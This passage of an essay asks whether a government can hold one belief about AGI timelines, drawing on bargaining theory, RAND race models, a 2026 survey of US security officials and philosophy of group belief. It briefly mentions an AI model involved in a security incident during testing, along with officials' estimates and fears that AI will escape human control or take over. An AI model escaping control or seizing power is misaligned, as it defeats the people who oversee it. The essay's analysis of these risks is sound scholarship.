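# Whether a state can hold a single belief about AI timelines

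## The state as a single player in models of AI rivalry

Scholars of international security often model the competition between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence much as an earlier generation modeled the nuclear arms race. In these models, two states each decide whether to press ahead or hold back. Much depends on when very capable AI will arrive, and each state has at most one expectation about that. A real government includes intelligence agencies, armed services, ministries, a legislature and a leader's staff, and the people who work in them may expect different things.

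Suppose two delegations meet to discuss a five-year limit on training the largest AI systems. In one delegation, an intelligence official expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, in two years. An economist from the trade ministry expects it in ten, and a general thinks it will never come. The intelligence official thinks the limit covers the years that matter most. The economist thinks it will expire before AGI arrives, and the general thinks it gives up useful progress to prevent something that won't happen anyway. It isn't obvious what their country expects, and their forecasts can't be averaged because one of them is "never".

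An AI timeline is a set of probabilities for the year in which AI reaches a stated level of ability. Someone might put 20 percent on the next three years, 50 percent on later years and 30 percent on never. Two officials who agree on everything else could give different dates because they define the level differently. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organization RAND, defines AGI as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is further off on any definition. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines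 it as AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks.

Experts do not agree on the dates either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it already exists. The officials of one government are unlikely to all agree on a year.

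### Fearon's puzzle

A bargaining model is a formal account of what two parties can agree on, given what each expects if they do not agree. The best-known one in the study of war comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war destroys things both sides value, both would have done better to adopt the eventual settlement beforehand, without fighting. Fearon therefore asks why rational leaders ever fight.

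In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can choose to fight for the whole sum instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each side between $31 and $69. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to no agreement. In general, suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the stake. A prefers a deal to war if its share is above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers one if A's share is below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a range exists as long as fighting costs anything.

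Fearon finds three explanations for war that are consistent with this arithmetic. Leaders may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misstate it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning changed little, because the German government had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". States may also face a commitment problem. Both prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have an incentive to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. Or the stake may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon considers this last explanation the weakest, since states can usually pay each other or link one issue to another.

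The example with $100 works because both sides accept the same odds. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split will satisfy both. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, Fearon holds that rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so conflicting estimates between rational states must come from secrets. He finds it "entirely plausible" that military analysts may also differ because the world is complicated and some people cope with it better than others, but he classes this as bounded rationality and outside his account. By the same rule, officials within a government who read the same reports should agree about AGI. If they don't, they either know different things or reason differently about a hard question, and a theory of strictly rational states does not cover the second case.

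These models use the unitary-actor assumption, which treats a state as one player with one set of beliefs and one set of aims. Fearon acknowledges the assumption in his first footnote, where he grants that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, though cumbersome, label for his subject. He does not offer it as a description of real governments. In the same note he sets aside wars that benefit the leaders who order them but harm the population, though he calls such mechanisms very important in practice. He defends the assumption by arguing that nobody can say how much domestic politics adds to the risk of war without first working out what ideal, undivided states would do.

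That is a fair defense, but it leaves out disagreement within a state, which appears in one of Fearon's own cases. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Fearon concludes that Japan and Russia disagreed about relative power, treating the chief of staff's estimate as Japan's. In a footnote he adds that estimates varied within the Japanese leadership, that few people above the junior ranks seem to have been highly confident, and that the navy wanted two more weeks to even the odds at sea.

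### Why the date matters

Dates enter Fearon's theory through preventive war. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is *p*<sub>1</sub> this year and will rise to *p*<sub>2</sub> next year and stay there. A would gladly promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing binds it to the promise. B fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value both states put on next year relative to this one. Then, even if A concedes everything it can this year, B does better to attack now whenever

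δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

Say A's chance stands at 50 percent, δ is 0.9, and war would do B damage worth twice the entire stake's annual value. B waits if A's chance will rise to 57 percent but attacks if it will rise to 58 percent.

If the same rise is ten years away, B has no reason to fight in the first year, because A can keep offering terms that B prefers to war until the eve of the shift. The size of the shift and B's costs are the same as before, but the right policy today is different. Two officials of B can therefore disagree about whether this is the last chance to act or there is plenty of time to talk, because one expects AGI next year and the other expects it in 2040.

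AGI might not shift power so abruptly. Rendall and colleagues think it might if AI systems that improve AI lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence, and they note that states afraid of a rival's decisive advantage have gone to war before. They also see reasons to doubt that the United States and China would do so, since both have nuclear weapons and policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see that its rival's AI systems were already improving this rapidly. On this account, the risk of war depends partly on what policymakers believe about AI timelines, and some policymakers may dismiss superintelligence while others in the same government take it seriously.

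The expected date of AGI also affects how much the years before it matter. Ordinary AI progress brings economic and military returns during those years, and in the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues find that these returns matter more the less likely AGI is to arrive in any given round. An official who expects a long wait will judge an agreement mostly by its effect on those returns, while one who expects a short wait will look mostly at who gets AGI first and how safely.

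### What recent models assume

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first gains more than the other, but if either accelerates, both face the added danger. When the advantage of racing exceeds that danger, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back. When the danger is greater, both can keep to the baseline pace if each trusts the other to do so.

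In the model, the two countries have the same information and therefore the same perceptions of the benefits and risks. They also know the chance of AGI in each round, which is constant. Companies do not act independently, since each country sets priorities that its firms follow. The report lists eleven assumptions that later work could change, including that the countries share the same perceptions and that private firms are not players. The list does not include the assumption that offices within a government agree about when AGI will arrive.

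Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed. They have a better reason than most to do so, because the argument they oppose relies on the same assumption. That argument holds that the United States must race to superintelligence before China gets there, and it works only if states understand what superintelligence would do for them, since otherwise they would have no motive to race. Katzke and Futerman state that they assume this understanding and do not argue for it. They then reason that such states would see a rival's project as a threat to their survival, and would prefer mutual restraint if they could verify it. They leave timelines aside as one of several questions on which researchers remain divided. Their assumption is legitimate in a reply to advocates of racing, but it is less useful for understanding a government in which one ministry takes superintelligence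 seriously and another does not.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, models the race as a series of games between two primary actors, the United States and China. In the simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds destabilizing new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, all of which make matters worse. Shared dangers that accumulate over time could eventually make cooperation attractive. Each addition changes what the countries face, but each country remains a single player throughout.

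*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest if losing control of the technology would be bad enough. The states play the game once, so the model has no arrival date for superintelligence. It does include a measure of uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but this has the same value for both states. Roussel and colleagues leave to future work the case in which each state has its own belief about how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be. They also write that they "treat nations themselves as rational actors", although policy comes out of many "nested games" inside each nation, and they mention the American party contest and its four-year presidential cycle.

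Their evidence still runs into this difficulty. To show that states increasingly fear a loss of control, they cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. They acknowledge that worry among scientists and the public need not change policy, so they rely on the official actions to show that states share the worry. But an executive order records what one administration was willing to sign, and doesn't establish what the Pentagon, the Treasury and Congress thought the danger was, let alone when they expected it.

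Less formal writing also treats the state as a single player in passing. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's center on the geopolitics of AGI, Mazarr considers what happens if either the United States or China "thinks" the other is on the verge of superintelligence. This shorthand is common and usually harmless, but here the argument depends on who in Washington or Beijing holds that belief.

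### Shared beliefs and single beliefs

These models simplify by assuming that rival states share the same belief and that each state holds only one belief. A modeler can drop either assumption while keeping the other.

If Washington expects AGI in 2029 and Beijing expects it in 2040, they disagree, but each still has a single belief. Existing theory can handle this case, since Fearon's work on private information is about such differences. If instead half the senior officials in each capital expect 2029 and half expect 2040, the two states' average forecasts are identical. But neither state has the single forecast that the model requires, and what each does will depend on which officials prevail. Pooling evidence could in principle lead rational states with one forecast each to converge, but it could leave divided governments just as divided if their officials had been interpreting the same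 evidence differently all along.

Political scientists objected to treating the state as a single actor long before anyone modeled a race to AGI. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that government policy comes from a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors, and explained the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 in three ways. In the rational-actor model, the United States weighs its options and picks the blockade because it applies pressure without starting a war. In the organizational-process model, the choice depends on what the armed services are ready to do. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, while the Navy had ships nearby and a plan for a blockade. In the bureaucratic-politics model, the blockade results from a contest among advisers, most of whom first wanted air strikes, while several of those closest to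 President Kennedy did not. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, judged that the models needed substantial reformulation, but they still suggest useful questions about an AI timeline. A rational-actor analyst takes the government's date for AGI as given and works out what policy follows. An organizational analyst asks which agency produced the date, by what routine and from what data, and an analyst of bureaucratic politics asks who gains if the leader believes it.

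## How far apart United States officials are on dates, and why

American officials rarely say in public what year they expect AGI, so the most direct evidence of their expectations comes from an anonymous survey. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

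### What national security practitioners expect

The researchers invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey. Of these, 87 percent work or once worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include retired generals, former under secretaries and people who have been senior directors on the National Security Council staff. The table shows where they have served. Its headcounts are approximate because the researchers published only percentages.

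| Department or agency | Share of those with government service | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 47% | 46 |
| State | 36% | 35 |
| Executive Office of the President | 33% | 32 |
| Intelligence agencies | 21% | 20 |
| Congress, including staff and support agencies | 17% | 16 |
| Energy, including the national laboratories | 13% | 13 |
| Commerce | 9% | 9 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | 6% | 6 |
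| Other | 14% | 14 |

The shares add up to 196 percent, so the average respondent has served in about two of these places and is counted in each. When asked about their expertise, 55 percent chose technology or technology policy and 35 percent chose defense. Economics was not a listed option, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve have no rows of their own, so the survey is a poor guide to what economic officials think.

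Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked when "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, would emerge. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of this. Someone who answered 2028, 2032 and 2050 would expect AGI around 2032 but see a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive by 2050.

The median best guess was 2032. Sixty-three percent expected AGI by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. Since the median was 2032, at most half can have named an earlier year, so at least 13 percent must have picked 2032 itself.

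These dates matter for the five-year limit on training that the two delegations discussed earlier. If it ran from 2027 through 2031, at least half of these respondents would expect it to expire before AGI arrived. Many of the others would expect AGI to arrive while it was in force.

The median date for superintelligence, or AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, was 2038. The median gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years. This differs from the six years between the two median dates because the median of individual gaps need not equal the gap between medians. Eighty-one percent expected the transition within ten years of AGI, while twenty respondents, or 18 percent of the sample, said it would never happen. If the 81 percent is also a share of the whole sample, almost all respondents thought superintelligence would either follow AGI within a decade or never arrive.

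Seventeen people gave three inconsistent dates, for example by putting their 10 percent year after their 50 percent year. Two more gave their dates in exactly reverse order, which the researchers corrected as a labeling mistake. So about one respondent in seven, in a group that mostly works on AI policy, did not give the consistent probabilities that bargaining models assume a whole state has.

The published results show the spread of early and late estimates only in charts. They do not split the forecasts by department, so they don't show whether people from the Pentagon expect AGI sooner than people from the State Department. To draw a combined curve, the researchers fitted a lopsided bell curve to each person's three dates, then repeatedly picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve. This gives everyone equal weight, although a deputy assistant secretary and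 an outside academic would not have equal influence on a real decision.

Respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39 percent confident, 39 percent skeptical and 5 percent very confident. Officials who expect a clear warning can adjust later if they have the year wrong, so a forecast matters less to them than to officials who expect no warning and have to act on the forecast.

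The officials also disagreed widely about the danger. The median estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. On AI development, 38 percent wanted to balance speed and safety, 32 percent favored safety and 29 percent favored speed. Even if officials agreed on a date, they could still want opposite policies.

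### Who answered, and who didn't

The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They warn that this convenience sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Their other data support this, since 93 percent of respondents have engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent work on AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs.

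The respondents may well expect AGI earlier than their colleagues do. Almost all of them agreed that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. One wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI", and others described colleagues only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago. This evidence is secondhand, and specialists tend to think everyone else neglects their subject. Still, it suggests that the median for all national security officials would be later than 2032, and that their views would vary more widely than the survey found.

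Timing may have affected the answers too. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, halfway through the survey, so early and late respondents judged slightly different evidence. The survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models was involved in a security incident during testing, and several similar disclosures by other organizations followed. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have been more cautious or conventional than they would have been on a form.

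A larger and more random sample would fix some of this, but it would still show only what individuals think. Respondents spoke for themselves, in confidence, and some have left government. Even if every respondent with Pentagon experience had said 2030, the secretary of defense could be planning for 2040.

### What officials have said in public

Public positions carry an institution's name but are much vaguer about time. The White House's position has changed direction more than once. Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn toward caution in two June 2026 directives: an executive order on AI security and a memorandum on AI in national security.

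According to Research & Development World, Trump was due on May 21 to sign a stricter version of the executive order that gave the government 90 days to review new models. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, phoned to argue that the review would slow American companies against China. The version he signed on June 2 made review voluntary and limited it to the last 30 days before release. The callers evidently thought that a three-month delay could matter in the race with China. We can infer something from this about how close they think the race is, but very little about when they expect AGI.

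By September Trump was dismissing the danger altogether. On September 14 he called himself the "Hoax Buster" on his Truth Social network and said the latest hoax was the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change. ABC News's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a conspiracy.

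Two weeks later Trump announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On October 4 he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, which he said many people consider "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, lead it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks among the other members. The group has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It answers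 to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...* (2026).

In November Trump softened his position further. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026) reported on his interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*. The interviewer asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to keep its lead over China. According to *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, Trump replied that the dangers were manageable, that he did not mind guardrails and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards. But he did not want regulation to leave the country a distant second to China. It remained unclear what kind of safeguards he would accept.

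Within eight weeks the president went from calling the danger a hoax to calling it manageable. He could have done so without changing his mind about when AGI will arrive, or without having any view on the question. A person can consistently think that AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution and that it won't take over the world. A Chinese analyst who took the September post as a sign of long American timelines, and the November interview as a sign of shorter ones, would be reading a forecast into statements that don't contain one.

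The table lists these statements alongside positions from elsewhere in the government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the positions from the Pentagon and Congress. The June entry draws on heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, which explains how the government is to test new models.

| Date | Who | Position | What it implies about when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
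| January 2025 | President | Ordered an end to earlier measures regulating advanced AI | No date |
| December 2025 | Pentagon | Told Congress that China's best models were closing the gap | No date; concerns the present |
| January 2026 | Pentagon | Judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment | No date; implies urgency |
| March 2026 | Senator Slotkin (Democrat) | Announced a bill to limit military AI in lethal force, domestic spying and nuclear weapons | No date; concerns current uses |
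| May 2026 | David Sacks, former White House adviser | Opposed a 90-day review of new models | No date; implies that months matter |
| June 2026 | National Security Agency, Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Received the task of writing a secret benchmark for advanced models | No date |
| July 2026 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Approved a ban on AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | No date |
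| August 2026 | Representatives Ogles (Republican) and Ramirez (Democrat) | Asked OpenAI for a briefing on its security incident | No date; concerns current systems |
| September 14, 2026 | President | Called fears of an AI takeover a hoax | No date; implies doubt about a takeover |
| October 4, 2026 | President | Created the Super Intelligence Force | No date; implies very large effects |
| November 2026 | President | Called the risks manageable and accepted some guardrails | No date |

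No entry names a year for AGI, and at most a few imply that it is near, though even those can be read another way. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. An institution might well write this because it expected AGI in 2028, or because it simply wanted better software than China's and never expected AGI at all. Congress did make the Pentagon look further ahead by requiring an AI Futures Steering Committee in its defense bill for 2026.

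The measures in Congress concern what AI does now. Several came after contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Senator Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill, and a bipartisan group in the House proposed to guarantee human authority over autonomous weapons. A legislator could support all of these measures whether they expect AGI next year, in 2050 or never.

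The table does not include the Federal Reserve, the Council of Economic Advisers or the Congressional Budget Office, but that is not evidence that they lack a view. Outside the Annual Threat Assessment, intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep their forecasts private. The table also contains no rejections of the term AGI. Those came from anonymous survey respondents, who risked less by rejecting it.

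### Different dates or different definitions

Suppose one official expects AGI in 2029 and another in 2036, but the first means AI that can do most office work and the second means AI that can also do everything a surgeon, a plumber and a platoon commander can do. If you asked them about both milestones, they might both say 2029 for the office work and 2036 for the rest. Then they agree about the future, and they would put the same probabilities into a bargaining model once somebody noticed that they meant different things by "AGI".

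Two officials can also disagree and never find out, because both say 2032 but mean different milestones. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come close to this problem when they write that their respondents' timelines resemble those of professional forecasters. One forecast they cite, from the website Metaculus, is for the first "weakly general" AI system. Human-level ability in all domains sounds considerably harder to achieve. If it is, similar dates would mean that the national security practitioners expect faster progress than the forecasters do.

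Every respondent to the survey answered the same question, so definitions cannot explain all the differences among their answers. Respondents could still interpret the survey's definition differently. It allowed for different degrees of autonomy, so a system that answers any question at a human level and one that runs a company for a year might both qualify. It also did not specify whether "emergence" means a working system in a laboratory or one that anybody can use, and those could be months or years apart.

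A vocal minority of respondents objected to the term AGI. One did not think AGI and superintelligence were useful ideas for policy, another thought the armed forces could improve their capabilities without any view on AGI, and some suspected companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment. These respondents declined to give a date because they think the question is badly posed, and a modeler who recorded their answer as "never" would be attributing to them a forecast they did not make.

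The government has since made its vocabulary harder to interpret. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House announced the order in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the "era of super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead, although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. An official who testifies that the department already uses super intelligence may be talking about a chatbot. Anyone comparing federal documents from before and after the order will have to check what "super intelligence" means in each.

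### Why offices reach different forecasts

Fearon's distinction between knowing different things and reasoning differently helps explain why officials who mean the same thing can still disagree. The clearest case of knowing different things is access to unreleased models. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, acknowledges that advanced AI raises new security questions for many agencies, but not all of them will see the same evidence. According to heise online, the National Security Agency tests new models against the secret benchmark, decides which ones count as frontier models, and then informs AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Companies can also ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify, so the testers may hear about some systems well before release.

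An analyst at the agency might therefore learn in March about abilities that an economist at the Commerce Department reads about in April. A month's head start should barely change a forecast for 2032. It could have more effect on an official's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in the next year or two, particularly if the new model is much better than the last. Some survey respondents said that their timelines had shortened in recent months, which suggests that new evidence changes minds. There is no direct evidence that officials with early access expect AGI sooner. Early access also wouldn't divide the security agencies neatly from the economic ones, because the Treasury helps to write the benchmark.

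Officials without access to the models, or without the skills to test them, depend on what companies tell them. Respondents to the Tkeshelashvili and colleagues survey repeatedly complained of this, describing a government with "no independent capacity for evaluation" and policymakers who struggle to tell promotion from technical reality. The dependence may be growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security.

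This dependence could push forecasts either way. An office that believes the companies will tend to expect AGI early, because the companies' leaders often do. An office disappointed by a product may discount everything the seller says. One respondent complained that companies promise that everything is possible while their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Two offices could hear the same company briefing and disagree more afterward. Daily use of the systems should eventually give officials their own evidence, though a model's performance on a badly organized military network may depend more on the network than on the model.

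Officials' views on dates also depend on the questions their offices have to answer. A procurement officer needs to know whether a tool works and when troops can have it. The National Security Agency's testers need to know whether a model crosses a threshold, and the Senate committee had to decide whether AI should have any part in launching a nuclear weapon. None of them needs a date for AGI to answer these questions. If asked for one, they will probably extrapolate from the systems in front of them. One survey respondent complained that the government treats AI as a tool to acquire when it should be thinking about how AI changes deterrence and the time available for decisions. An official planning deterrence for the 2030s can hardly avoid forecasting how AI will develop.

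Staff background is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it concerns aims more than dates. Asked what opportunities AI offers, most respondents talked about preventing conflict, while a vocal minority thought the real advantage lay in American primacy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that these views differed by profession, but they did not publish a similar comparison for AGI forecasts. Some of the most important differences may also be between ranks. Respondents said senior officials lacked technical expertise. If so, a young engineer would disagree more with the head of the same office than with an engineer in a rival department. Confidence also varied with rank in Fearon's Japanese case.

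A student of bureaucratic politics would probably first explain the disagreement over dates by budget interests, but that explanation has the least evidence behind it. An office that wants money for large AI projects benefits if Congress believes that AGI is close, while an office that buys ships over thirty years benefits if Congress does not. In the survey's one relevant exercise, respondents divided 100 points of hypothetical funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. An even split would give each about 17 points. AI with software and cybersecurity received 22 on average, and the other five stayed within two points of an even share. Most individuals also spread their points across nearly all six, so the averages do not hide strong rivalries.

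Respondents showed no sign of loyalty to their old departments' budgets. But they were allocating hypothetical money anonymously, and many had no current budget to defend. A serving official who has to justify next year's request to Congress faces pressures that an anonymous survey removes. A researcher could measure those pressures by asking officials for the same forecast twice, once in private and once under their office's name. Giving every office the same written definition of what they are forecasting, and then the same test results, would show how much of the remaining disagreement came from differing definitions and how much from unequal access to information.

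## What would count as a state's belief

Even with the same definition and the same test results, some officials would expect AGI sooner than others. Newspapers would still print sentences like "the United States expects AGI by 2032", and it isn't obvious what would make one true. Philosophers have argued about such sentences for decades, mostly in relation to juries, committees and companies. List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, warns that people get confused when they don't distinguish a summary of the members' beliefs from a belief of the group itself. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, finds at least ten meanings for such sentences and recommends that people stop using them. Anyone building a bargaining model would struggle to follow that advice, since the model requires a probability for each player.

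### Counting officials

The simplest answer is that a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes this summative view to Anthony Quinton, who set it out in 1975. On this view, the United States expects AGI by 2032 if most of its members do, but the name "United States" doesn't specify who counts as a member.

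Pettigrew points out that "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is about most Russians, while a sentence about what Russia believed at the start of its 1917 peace talks with Germany is about a few diplomats. A sentence about what a state believes about AGI could refer to the public, the civil service, senior national security officials or the delegation at a negotiation, and the majority view might differ between these groups. The 63 percent that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found is a share of a group of people with an unusual interest in AI, some of whom have left the government.

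It is also unclear how large the majority has to be. Pettigrew argues that this depends on what the listener will do with the answer. If 70 percent of the scientists behind a climate report think warming will stay below three degrees, a historian can fairly write that their panel believes it, but someone about to set policy may need a larger share. The minority's views matter too. If 63 percent of officials expect AGI by 2032 and the rest have no opinion, it seems natural to say that their government expects it, but less natural if the rest are sure that AGI is decades away. A head count also ignores confidence, since an official who sees a 51 percent chance of AGI by 2032 counts the same as one who sees a 95 percent chance. Combining the officials' probabilities would avoid this, but it has its own difficulties.

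Most members of a group can also share a belief that has nothing to do with the group. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert illustrates this with two committees that happen to have the same members. Suppose the same seven officials sit on a committee for chip export controls and on another that allocates parking spaces. All seven expect AGI by 2032, and each knows that the others do. It would still be odd to say that the parking committee expects AGI by 2032.

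### Positions that nobody has to believe

*Modelling collective belief* (Gilbert, 1987) instead proposes a joint acceptance model, in which a group believes something when its members have openly and jointly committed to letting it stand as the group's view, even if none of them personally believes it. If the president's senior advisers agreed to treat 2032 as the date for AGI, an adviser who privately expected 2045 would have to use 2032 when working with the others. That adviser could disagree aloud only with a preface such as "I personally believe", and no adviser could cancel the commitment alone.

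Officials distinguish their own views from those of their institutions. On March 19, 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to a House committee. She said the briefing "does not represent my personal views or opinions" but the assessments of the intelligence community (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). One assessment was that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. Gabbard could have privately doubted this without changing the community's position. Jay Clayton held the post by October, but a change of director does not by itself revise an assessment. The assessment gives a year for China's goal but not for AGI, so it doesn't show that the intelligence community expects AGI by 2032, let alone that the United States does.

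Gilbert's model fits a small group of advisers better than a country. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela objected that an assembly-line worker at IBM has made no commitment about what IBM believes. Gilbert answers that the directors can make the commitment, and a convention can make their view the company's. Applying this to the United States would require specifying whose agreement counts. White House advisers might agree to expect AGI in 2032 while Congress writes budgets on the assumption that it is a long way off.

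A more serious objection to joint acceptance is that it fails to count some group lies as lies. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey considers a lightly fictionalized Philip Morris in Oxford University Press's *Group belief* and later in her book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). The tobacco company's directors all know that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they agree on an official position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor bad for health, and they advertise accordingly. Joint acceptance implies that the company believes its advertisements and therefore isn't lying.

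The members of a US cabinet might all expect AGI by 2028 but agree to tell Beijing they expect it in 2040, so as not to seem desperate for a deal. If a state believed whatever its leaders jointly accepted, the United States would then expect AGI in 2040. There would be no difference between what it believed and what it said, and Fearon's private-information explanation of war depends on that difference.

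On Lackey's own account, as Pettigrew reports it, a group holds a belief only if a significant share of its members hold it and their reasons don't seriously contradict each other when put together. Suppose half of a government's officials expect AGI by 2032 because they think larger models will be enough, and the other half expect it by then because they think larger models have reached their limit and a new method is close. On Lackey's account, the government does not expect AGI by 2032, even though every official does.

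Pettigrew disagrees. In his example, scientists who accept a theory for opposite reasons still fund research on it and teach it to students, so it makes sense to say that their community believes it. He seems right about a single decision. The reasons matter more over a five-year agreement, because news that larger models had stalled would lead half of these officials to expect later dates and encourage the other half.

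### Three offices and one decision

Governments have procedures for turning many opinions into one position. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group organized this way can be an agent in its own right. On this kind of account, the United States expects AGI by 2032 if it has adopted that date through its procedures and its offices then reason and act on it. The Pentagon would schedule purchases around 2032, and negotiators would assume that date when working out what a five-year limit was worth.

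Every member of a group can disagree with the group's conclusion. Pettigrew describes jurors who know from inadmissible evidence that a defendant is guilty, but find him not guilty because the judge has told them to set that evidence aside. Similarly, an interagency group that had promised not to use a company's confidential test results could settle on 2035, even if every member had seen the results and privately expected 2029.

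Reasonable procedures can produce positions that contradict each other. Suppose three offices must decide whether to open talks on limiting AI. They agree that the government should negotiate now if and only if AGI will arrive by 2030 (P) and inspectors can verify an agreement in time (Q).

| Office | P: AGI by 2030 | Q: verification in time | Negotiate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
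| Military | No | Yes | No |
| Economic ministry | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each office is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the decision that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives a version with three premises that has an even odder result. Suppose the third premise is that the rival will keep its word, and that the military and the ministry accept it while the intelligence agencies do not. Each premise still has a majority of two to one, but all three offices now oppose talks.

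List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider procedures that meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap views, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the procedure treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.

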